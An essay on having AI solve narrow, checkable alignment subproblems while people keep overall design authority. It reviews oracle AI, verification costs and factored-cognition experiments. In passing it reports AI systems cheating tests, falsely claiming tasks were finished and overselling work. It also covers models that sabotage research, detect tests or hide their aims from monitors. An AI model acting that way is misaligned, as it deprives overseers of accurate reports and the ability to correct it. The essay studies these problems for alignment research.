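# Delegating bounded alignment subproblems to AI while people keep the overall design

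## What stays with people and what goes to the AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. One proposal for using AI in alignment research is that people design the aligned system themselves and delegate only bounded subproblems to AI, such as proving a lemma, measuring what one setting does, or building a single component to a specification.

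People may need AI's help with alignment because making very capable systems safe may take a great deal of research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, worries that AI could greatly speed up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, who he thinks would then probably run out of time. AI could do much of the safety work too, but nobody has established that the AI doing it is aligned. It may make mistakes, it may produce whatever its evaluators tend to approve, and in the worst case it may pursue its own aims and sabotage the research. Researchers are therefore interested in getting useful work out of an AI that people only partly trust, and using that work to build a safer successor.

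The proposal's value depends on how much of the design people still decide once AI supplies many of the pieces. It also depends on whether alignment can be split into narrow subproblems at all, which is far from obvious.

### The oracle idea

The hope of asking a machine to help design its successor goes back to the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine of Newton's ability or better, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, he suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also wanted only one of these "futuristic oracles" to exist in the end, under the control of the United Nations. Good (1966) later wrote that the first machine to far surpass every human intellect would be the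 last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this picture, people ask how to control the machine and it supplies the whole method.

An oracle AI is an AI restricted to answering questions, with no power to act in the world. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is attractive because a system that only talks seems easier to contain than one that acts. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an oracle must still decide what information to gather, what to compute and which of a vast number of possible replies to give. Something has to steer those choices, he wrote, though people who propose an oracle tend to assume that it needs no goals. A naively built oracle might even fill the universe with tiny users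 who ask tiny questions that are easy to answer.

Others accepted that the machine might be hostile and looked for questions that would be safe to ask it anyway. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using such a machine only for problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After readers objected to his scheme for motivating the machine, he added a note that the scheme did not work. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom criticised each of the available methods of controlling oracles and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A system can change the world through its answers alone, because people act on them.

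Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he sorted advanced AI into four "castes". Katja Grace summarised the chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). Besides the oracle, the castes are the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next; the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives; and the tool, which may have no goals of its own. Bostrom thought each caste could more or less emulate the others, so the differences lie in how people try to control them. He also thought an oracle with the wrong goals might still be useful. *From Superinelligence* [sic], an anonymous reader's notes on the book, explains why: people can ask it for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, and can use several oracles to check one another.

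A question that is safe to give an AI can also be useless. *Oracle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might manage to build it safely, but according to the entry, nobody can see how to use it to save the world. This objection applies more strongly to a lone theorem-prover than to a programme that asks for many different pieces. Still, anyone who favours such a programme should explain how the pieces would combine into an aligned system.

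In a series of posts that began with *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), Tor Barstad supposes that people have a superintelligent system locked in a box and do not know whether it is aligned. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) They could ask it for the best source code for an aligned AGI, written so that people can verify it easily, but a system that was only pretending to be aligned would return something just as convincing as an honest answer. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is much harder to fake. Barstad suggests keeping to requests whose answers are hard to fake and using each verified result to widen the range of things that people can verify next.

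Barstad suggests that people ask for a narrow program that generates answers of the kind they need, rather than for an answer itself, because they can read the program and test it against data they already have. They can also ask a separate copy of the system for the answer directly and check whether it matches the program's output. They can have other AI systems, and people where possible, write the same module independently. They can limit the system's output, for instance by letting it point to suspicious lines of code without explaining them. Barstad concedes that even pointing directs people's attention, as a magician does.

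He offered this as an outline, without experiments, and hoped only to bring the total risk well below 50 percent. The most useful objection came from a commenter on the post, who found machine-checkable proofs attractive but wrote that finding the right specification is one of the biggest challenges in formal methods (the mathematical verification of software). The commenter added that specification seems harder to hand to an unfriendly AI than proving. If that is right, people are the obvious candidates to keep the job of saying what the system should do.

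### Three degrees of delegation

Barstad's two requests, the source code and the conjecture, both go to a system that can only answer, but they leave people with very different amounts of design authority. Design authority is the power to decide what parts a system has, how they connect and when it is good enough to use. An oracle that provides a complete blueprint has made nearly every design decision, even though it has no power to act.

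At the lowest degree of delegation, the AI answers bounded questions that fit into a design people have already drawn up. It decides how to reach each answer, but not why the question matters or what happens to the result.

At the next degree of delegation, the AI proposes whole designs and people approve or reject them. People formally keep the final decision, but they no longer choose how the parts are arranged, and their review is only as useful as their ability to spot a design's flaws. Grace raised a version of this problem about genies that describe their plans before acting. A plan has too many consequences for anyone to read through, so the genie has to summarise them. If it misunderstands its users' values, it cannot be relied on to include the details that would alarm them.

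At the highest degree of delegation, the AI picks the research questions, carries out the experiments, judges the results and decides what to try next. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike) for AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. People might still watch such a system's output and step in when they find a problem. Carlsmith calls it "hand-off" when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

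A project can delegate some parts to AI more than others. For example, a team can keep control of the rule for releasing a system while leaving one component entirely to AI, so it makes sense to ask separately who decides about each part.

### A model that reports what it believes

Suppose a team wants a language model that reports what it believes. It first needs a testable definition of "believes". The team decides that the model's belief about a question is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a particular reply. A false report is an answer given under pressure that contradicts the neutral one. The pressure might come from a user who plainly wants to hear something else. Choosing this definition is already a design decision, and a debatable one, since a model might misreport under neutral conditions too.

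The design has five parts:

- a data set of questions, each in a neutral and a pressured version, with labels that mark the false reports;
- a reward rule, which scores each answer during training as R = Q − λF, where Q is a rating of the answer's quality, F is 1 for a false report and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty weight;
- a training recipe, which sets the order and length of the training steps;
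- a monitor, a separate program that reads the finished model's answers and flags suspect ones;
- a release test on fresh questions, with a rule that says which results are good enough.

The team holds the design authority because it chose these parts, their connections and the release rule. For example, it ruled that the monitor's flags never enter the reward rule, because training against the flags could produce a model that avoids being flagged but keeps misreporting. If an AI had proposed the whole design, it might have fed the flags into the reward rule, which would probably have improved the figures, and the team would have had to notice the flaw in a finished plan.

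The interfaces between the parts specify what each part may assume about the others and what it must guarantee to them. The monitor may assume that every answer arrives with its question. It must guarantee that it misses no more than 1 percent of false reports of the kind in its trial set, and the release rule relies on that figure.

The team now uses AI for three things. Each is a bounded subproblem, meaning that people set the question, the permitted means and the acceptance test before the AI starts. An answer must pass the acceptance test before it enters the design.

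The request for a proof concerns the monitor's guarantee. In a trial on 10,000 false reports, drawn independently from one source, the monitor missed 50. That is 0.5 percent, but the draw may have been lucky and the true rate higher. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the team can say with 99 percent confidence only that the true rate is at most 0.005 + √(ln 100 / 20,000), or about 2 percent. The interface requires a rate of at most 1 percent. So the team writes down a sharper claim, that a monitor with a true miss rate above 1 percent would miss 50 or fewer out of 10,000 with probability below 1 in 100, and asks the AI to prove it. Even with a valid proof, the team would still have to judge whether those 10,000 false reports resemble the ones that the model will produce in use.

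| Request | What the team fixes beforehand | Acceptance test | What the AI still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the bound on the monitor's errors | The exact claim, with its numbers and its assumption of independent draws | A proof-checking program accepts the proof | The route of the proof |
| Measure the effect of the penalty weight λ | Five values of λ, the training recipe, three runs per value, and the two figures to report (false reports and answer quality) | The team reruns one value, picked at random after the AI has reported, and gets the same figures within an agreed margin | The code that runs the experiment |
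| Build the data set | Topics, size and format, and a ban on any access to the release test | The format checks pass, and people who label a random sample of 500 pairs disagree with the AI on 15 at most | The wording of every question and the mix within each topic |

If the penalty weight λ is 0, the model is not penalized for a false report, but a very large λ may teach it to answer so vaguely that its answers cannot contradict anything. The AI measures this trade-off, and the team picks the value of λ.

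The AI has far more choice in building the data set than in writing the proof. Any valid proof serves the design equally well, but thousands of different data sets would pass the sampling check, and models trained on them would behave differently in ways the check doesn't detect. Researchers call a task like the proof crisp, because it has clear success criteria that experts agree on. Judging whether a data set is good is closer to a fuzzy task, on which competent experts may disagree.

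## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

The acceptance test for the proof settles much more than the one for the data set. A team can look for differences like this before it hands a question to an AI, by asking four things about it:

1. Can people write down, before the AI starts, what counts as a right answer? If they can't, they should narrow the question until they can, or keep it.
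2. Does it cost less to check an answer than to produce one? If not, people may as well do the work themselves, unless they could not have produced the answer at all.
3. Is human judgement reliable wherever the check depends on it? If people regularly approve wrong answers of this kind, a second reviewer with the same blind spots adds little.
4. What would a wrong answer do if nobody caught it? A mistake that only wastes a training run calls for a light check. One that could put a deceptive model into use may be a reason to keep the question even if it does well on everything else.

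Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven characteristics that matter when people or AI agents delegate tasks to one another, including how subjective, verifiable, critical and reversible a task is. They argue that if a task is easy to verify, the delegator does not have to trust whoever does it, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or intensive oversight. They also warn that an AI may be reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to go along with what people ask. Given a vague brief, an AI may guess what the client means, where a human contractor would often ask, and return a polished answer to a question nobody intended. People therefore need to settle what counts as success before they delegate the task.

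### What checking costs

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. Someone in the audience brought up digital signatures, which are a clear case of this imbalance because anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the secret key can make one. Claims that something is absent tend to be harder to check. If an AI reports that no wording makes a model misreport its beliefs, a reviewer who doubts it has to search through the wordings again.

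*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the trade-off for a worker who can either do a task or delegate it and check the result. Let C_w be the cost of doing the task, C_a the cost of using the AI, and C_v(s) the cost of checking with effort s. The AI is right with probability p_a, and a check with effort s catches a wrong answer with probability φ(s). When the worker catches an error, they redo the task. Delegating therefore costs on average

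C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) φ(s) C_w,

and it saves work when this is less than C_w. Checking becomes more expensive as it goes deeper, because obvious errors are cheap to find and the rest may take a full recomputation or an outside expert.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the team would need 400 hours to write the data set in the running example, 5 hours to instruct the AI to write it, and 20 hours to check the AI's version. The AI's data set is sound with probability 0.8, and the check catches an unsound one with probability 0.75. Delegation then takes 5 + 20 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 400 = 85 hours on average, 315 fewer than if the team wrote the data set itself.

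This sum counts only labour, and on that basis the team would do best to skip the check, because it would then spend 5 hours and never find anything to redo. But an unsound data set gets through the check with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the team has to estimate how large a loss that would be, in hours of labour. If the loss is above 315 / 0.05 = 6,300 hours, the team should check harder or write the data set itself (assuming that its own version would be sound). Repeating a few weeks of training would probably be a smaller loss than that, but releasing a model that deceives its users could be a far larger one.

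### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike. Writing code for an experiment is near the crisp end, and deciding what a research paper implies is near the fuzzy end. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on training models with human ratings, gives more everyday examples of fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether one response is less offensive than another or whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

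A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. It is difficult to say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light despite a lack of evidence. If judges share a mistake like that, their agreement is no sign that they are right.

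Physicists gave up the aether because experiments eventually contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, since people might discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from a simulated trading account to a real one and learn something at each step. Griffin thinks alignment might have no equivalent steps, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence and correct it after the catastrophe.

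An error the team misses does less harm if a later stage is likely to reveal it. In the running example, if the AI measures the effect of the penalty weight λ wrongly, the finished model will probably give vague answers and the team will notice. A mistake in the release test is worse, because there is no later stage before the model reaches its users.

How easily a task can be supervised also depends on who is reviewing it. Bowkis and colleagues note that some tasks are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for anyone else, and they expect alignment tasks to get harder to supervise as AI agents produce more elaborate work. So the team should ask whether its own reviewers can check the answers. It could plant known errors in a data set and count how many the reviewers find. This is a small version of an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team prompts an AI to hide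 errors in a body of research and another team tries to catch them. However, planted errors only show how reviewers do on mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

### Judgement calls inside crisp-looking tasks

Some tasks look well defined because people have set the goal, but the AI still has to decide dozens of details. Bowkis and colleagues use automated red teaming as an example, in which an AI searches for ways to make another model misbehave. The AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Each choice affects whether the experiment is valid.

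Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The agent might call the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. The code would run correctly, and a reviewer who read it for bugs would find none. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also detect a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

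They give four main reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval pushes an AI towards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. An AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, as with the file name. Its arguments may become too unfamiliar for people to follow. And agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, which matters most when people combine many results into one judgement. The volume of AI research makes all of this worse, because it pressures reviewers to read quickly.

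None of this requires an AI that wants to sabotage the work, a possibility the paper sets aside. Its evidence that models produce flawed work is fairly strong. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. But people caught these errors on tasks designed to expose them, so the figures don't show how often reviewers miss errors, or whether reviewers miss more of an AI's errors than of a colleague's. The paper supports its claim that AI errors are harder to catch with an argument, not a measured comparison.

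Many of the hidden choices are harmless, and a team that tried to review all of them would lose the benefit of delegating. Keeping each question small is an easier precaution. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay based on personal experience with current systems, describes AIs that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they stopped early, mostly on harder and larger tasks. Small questions leave less room for this, though even a small one can go wrong, as in the case of the file name.

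### Measuring something and choosing what to measure

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts the alignment work that AI might take over into three types, according to what automating it would require. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments based on a given idea of the goal. Conceptual research involves working out what the goal should be, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct alignment work to engineering.

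He classes the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual research, even though in current practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. He does so because AI could plausibly automate the rest of empirical research without it. Once a metric exists, an agent can try different training methods and see whether the metric improves. The agent has no similar way to check whether the metric was a good one to improve, because conceptual work has no verifiable signal of progress. He argues that if AI can do large amounts of empirical work before it can do conceptual work, specifying better metrics for it to measure and target becomes more valuable.

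*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used automated researchers on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. According to the paper, these scores are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in use. The researchers also checked that the fixes preserved the models' abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, but not other abilities, which the fixes may have harmed. Someone had to decide which abilities to protect, and that decision affected which fixes looked successful.

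Carlsmith similarly sorts research by how people evaluate it. For the easiest kind, they only check whether an agreed figure improved. For the next kind, which he calls normal science, they judge whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can do little except think about it. He believes much alignment research is normal science and that humanity has a good record of evaluating it, so he is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. They disagree mainly over how much the small judgement calls inside ordinary experiments matter.

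Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. If people can't judge an answer, they might still trust an AI that has done well on similar questions whose answers they could judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm the AI does as well on the harder questions without some way of judging its answers to them. Delegating bounded subproblems avoids much of this dispute, since people choose questions whose answers they can check directly.

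### Why narrow delegation needs less trust

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out how much alignment a person needs before it makes sense to delegate. The person, called the principal, has probabilities π for the possible states of the world and a utility function u, which measures how good each outcome is for her. The AI, called the agent, has probabilities and utilities of its own, and the principal is unsure what they are. She "values" the agent if, for every decision problem and every act a available in it,

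E_π[u(the agent's choice)] ≥ E_π[u(a)].

She expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing for herself, whatever the problem turns out to be.

If a principal and an agent have the same utilities and differ only in their beliefs, the principal is willing to delegate everything exactly when she totally trusts the agent. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. If their utilities may differ too, Herrmann and colleagues prove a more demanding condition. For every pair of acts, if the principal would prefer one to the other after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Being willing to delegate everything therefore requires near-perfect alignment.

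Delegating one kind of problem requires much less agreement between principal and agent. Suppose the principal must accept or refuse a bet that wins 1 − x dollars if it rains and loses x dollars if it doesn't. She thinks rain has a probability of 0.5. The agent's probability will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and she regards the agent as so overcautious that 0.6 would convince her that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. At x = 0.5, she expects the agent to accept exactly when it is going to rain, which would earn her 0.25 dollars on average, whereas choosing for herself would earn nothing on average. At every other x, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself. She still disagrees with the agent about some bets. At x = 0.9, for example, an agent with a probability of 0.6 refuses a bet that she would consider a sure win if she knew that probability. She should nevertheless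 let the agent handle all bets on rain.

Narrowness alone doesn't make delegation wise, as another of their examples shows. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so always opening it earns her 2 on average. Before deciding for her, Bob learns one value that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens or refuses when she wouldn't want him to. His choices then earn her about 1.92, so she should keep the decision.

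Herrmann and colleagues also observe that delegating can be worthwhile even if the agent wants the worst for the principal, as long as the worst the agent can do still leaves her better off than her own best option would. A good acceptance test creates something close to this situation. With the proof, the AI's reasons for choosing one valid route over another hardly matter. The sampling check on the data set doesn't give this protection.

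The theorems assume that the principal and the agent are ideal reasoners who maximise expected utility, which neither people nor current AI systems are. More importantly for alignment, the case for delegating a particular kind of problem depends on the principal's estimate of how the agent's aims differ from hers. If a system might be hiding its aims, that estimate is partly a guess, so the team has more reason to rely on the acceptance test.

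### Eight questions from the running example

The table applies the four tests to questions that the team designing the truthful model might want to hand over.

| Question for the AI | Can people define success beforehand? | Is checking cheaper than producing? | Is human judgement reliable? | Cost of an undetected error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the stated bound on the monitor's errors | Yes | Yes, a program checks the proof | The proof needs none, but the statement does | Very low for the proof itself | Hand over |
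| Measure false reports and answer quality at five values of λ | Yes | Yes, 3 repeat runs against 15 | Yes | A poor choice of λ, which later tests may reveal | Hand over |
| Make the training code faster without changing its results | Yes, the same results on a fixed short run | Yes | Yes | Usually a wasted training run | Hand over |
| Build the data set | Partly | Yes, by sampling | Good on single pairs, weak on the overall mix | Truthful reports on some topics only | Hand over once people have fixed the topics |
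| Find the λ with the fewest false reports on the release test | Yes, apparently | Yes | Apparently not needed | A weak model passes the test | Keep (looks safe) |
| Write the program that puts the release questions to the model | Yes, apparently | Yes | Poor at noticing what gives a test away | A model that is truthful only under test reaches users | Keep (looks safe) |
| Decide whether the model's answer under neutral conditions is what it believes | No | No | Doubtful | The whole design measures the wrong thing | Keep |
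| Decide whether all the evidence justifies release | No | No | Systematically wrong, if Bowkis and colleagues are right | An unsafe model reaches users | Keep |

If the AI is asked which λ gives the fewest false reports on the release test, anyone can check its answer by rerunning the test, but the test is no longer fresh. Suppose all five values of λ produce models with a true false-report rate of 3 percent, the test has 1,000 questions, and the release rule allows at most 2.5 percent. Each model would have about a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If the five results vary independently, at least one model would pass about two times in three, and the AI would pick one that passed. Its answer would be correct, but the team would release a model that breaks the release rule. The team can avoid this by choosing λ on separate questions and running the release test once, on the chosen model.

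The program for the release test could pass the obvious acceptance test, asking every question and recording every answer, and still open each question with the same stock phrase. A model might learn to associate that phrase with tests. So although the coding looks routine, people should write, or at least read in full, everything that reaches the model under test. They should also compare it with what real users send, because a reviewer who only looks for bugs would have no reason to object to a stock phrase. The team could still let an AI write the parts that store and count the answers.

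## Splitting the alignment problem into such questions

The eight questions about the truthful model came from a design that somebody had already divided into parts. A team that starts from alignment as a whole has to divide the problem into questions itself. If its list leaves something out, the team can get every answer right and still not have an aligned system.

### What makes a split good

Splitting a problem helps because it shrinks the search for a solution. The forum post *My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains that degrees of freedom multiply in an unsplit problem but add up once people split it. If a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations to consider. If the choices fall into four groups of five that don't affect one another, there are only 4 × 2^5 = 128 cases to compare. The reduction depends on the groups being independent, and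 in real problems they rarely are completely.

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described a weaker condition in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are strong and the interactions between parts are weak, though not negligible. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature can ignore the other rooms over the next few minutes, and needs only their average temperatures over a longer period. People can study parts like these separately if somebody keeps track of the few quantities that pass between them.

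In the running example, the penalty weight λ and the data set interact strongly. If a new data set puts the model under more pressure, the model gives more false reports, so the same λ has a larger effect on its training. A measurement of λ on the old data may be useless for the new set. The team should settle the data set first, or treat the two as one question. The monitor is easier to separate, because it depends on the other parts only through the kind of answers the finished model gives.

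In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas compared two ways to divide a program among several programmers. His example was a small program that makes an alphabetical index. The first version followed the order of the work, with separate modules to read, rearrange, sort and print the lines. Every module depended on how the computer stored the lines, so changing the storage format meant rewriting all of them. In the second version, only one module depended on the format, and the others got the text through it. Parnas advised programmers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules.

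By this standard, the five parts of the truthful model are less separate than they look. The data set's labels, the reward rule, the monitor and the release test all depend on the team's debatable definition of a false report, so the team would have to revise four of the five parts if it changed that definition. Following Parnas, it could put the definition into one labelling program that the other parts call. It would still have to retrain the model after a change, but it wouldn't have to redesign everything. People could then work on the doubtful judgement in one place while AI answers questions that don't depend on the details, though the program wouldn't make the definition itself more correct.

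A split also needs an argument that the finished system will do what people want if every part meets its guarantee. (Parts that are safe separately may still be unsafe together, which is a problem for the assembly stage.) Without that argument, one missing or indivisible subproblem can defeat the whole plan. Alignment might contain a piece that can't be divided, even though some complicated jobs, such as those done on assembly lines, divide well.

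The parts of a research programme need not match the parts of the finished system, however. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, came from a search in which researchers listed desirable properties, found schemes that had some of them, and eventually found one that had them all. The final method does not have a separate component for each property. Bounded questions can help in this way even if their answers can't be combined directly, but someone then has to find the design that unites them, and acceptance tests for the separate answers don't cover that step.

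### The client who does not understand the problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people could successfully outsource alignment research while they understand so little of it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. He thinks the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck when people outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. Most schemes for automating alignment try to make the AI a better expert, which does little to reduce the client's ignorance.

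He starts with the request, arguing that people who don't understand a problem don't know what they need, what to ask or even what is logically possible. A bounded subproblem offers some protection because its author has to write the acceptance test first. Anyone who tried to write a test for seven mutually perpendicular lines on a flat page would soon find that no drawing could pass it. But a team can write an excellent test for a question that doesn't matter, and checking the answer carefully won't reveal that.

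Wentworth then argues that an ignorant client can't recognise a bad answer. He imagines somebody asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague confirms this with tools for inspecting the model's internals, and their boss concludes that the answer must be reliable because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with the outcome. Similarly, people who can't tell expert alignment research from an imitation can't reliably reward the expert kind during training.

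The usual reply is that checking is easier than producing, as Leike argues for academic research. A review of the essay points out that if people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't invented, even a correct solution to alignment would fail to convince anyone. People also constantly outsource skilled work, and this can produce things no individual could design, such as a modern airliner.

Much of that outsourcing has safeguards that alignment lacks. Some clients could have done the work themselves, and others buy a standard product, such as a simple will. Useless treatments easily fool patients, but other doctors can often spot them. Sometimes the result is obvious: a president who knows nothing about rockets can see whether the astronauts came back from the Moon. But an AI that only pretends to be aligned can look just like one that is. The reply therefore works well for questions with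 a reliable test but is weak on whether the whole system is aligned. A team that delegates only bounded subproblems can rely on the reply for those with such a test, but it still has to judge the whole system itself.

The last step of Wentworth's argument, that a client who doesn't know the work has failed can't improve by trial and error, seems too pessimistic about current systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect. He also recommends "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what a successful method ought to find or fix. These let a team notice some failures and try again. Hubinger expects direct review and detection to become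 harder as models learn to hide their aims and do things too complex for people to follow. Similarly, Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

Wentworth's own remedy is for the client to have at least some expertise. He expects even partial knowledge to help, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the mistake about the language model. Better interfaces could help too. He recalls a story about an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they landed, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer of such an interface must already know which mistakes people will make.

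The remedy describes the kind of people who would need to hold design authority under the proposal. Wentworth thinks they need to understand how to align systems much smarter than people, which is hard because nobody has such a system to test ideas on. Hubinger, who favours automating alignment research, also wants people to keep working on its hard parts. He argues that otherwise they won't know what they are automating and can't judge how well the AI is doing. If both are right, a team that saves 315 hours by delegating a data set should spend a good part of that time on the questions it kept.

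### Experiments on factored cognition

Researchers have tested a more ambitious kind of splitting. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) credits Andreas Stuhlmüller with the factored cognition hypothesis that people can divide tasks into small and mostly independent subtasks. The hypothesis matters to alignment because it is easier to train an AI to imitate ten minutes of a person's work than ten years. If large problems divide into ten-minute pieces, many copies of such an AI might solve them together, each doing only simple work that people understand.

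*Solving math problems by relay* describes a test from late 2018. Each participant spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than a single person would have. One participant remembered ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read and gave no clear next step. The groups made more progress when somebody had isolated a piece that a newcomer could write without understanding the rest, such as a fast test for whether a number is prime. An organiser later said the experiment did not support a firm conclusion about the hypothesis, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the difficulty.

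Ought, a non-profit that set out to make AI useful for open-ended questions, first had people break tasks into pieces and solve them. In 2019 it turned to breaking down the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that splitting any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge who could read no more than 650 characters chose between two answers to a question about a music review. One answer came from an honest expert who had read the whole review, the other from an expert trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and for each one another judge used the same method to decide which expert's reply to trust.

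These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. It conceded that it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

In the next experiment, Ought (2020) used short arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

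The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69 percent. It accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the passing mark and the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy fell to 59 or 55 percent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

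The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One claim held that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer had stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges didn't notice that no subclaim connected the two, and the opposing expert couldn't point out the gap by quoting the review. A team that divides alignment into questions could likewise answer every question correctly and fail to notice that nothing connects the answers.

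Ought later moved into forecasting and then built Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought's experiments did not settle the hypothesis. They were also more restrictive than the proposal to delegate subproblems, because nobody doing the work could see the whole problem, whereas a design team can see all of it and fix a bad split.

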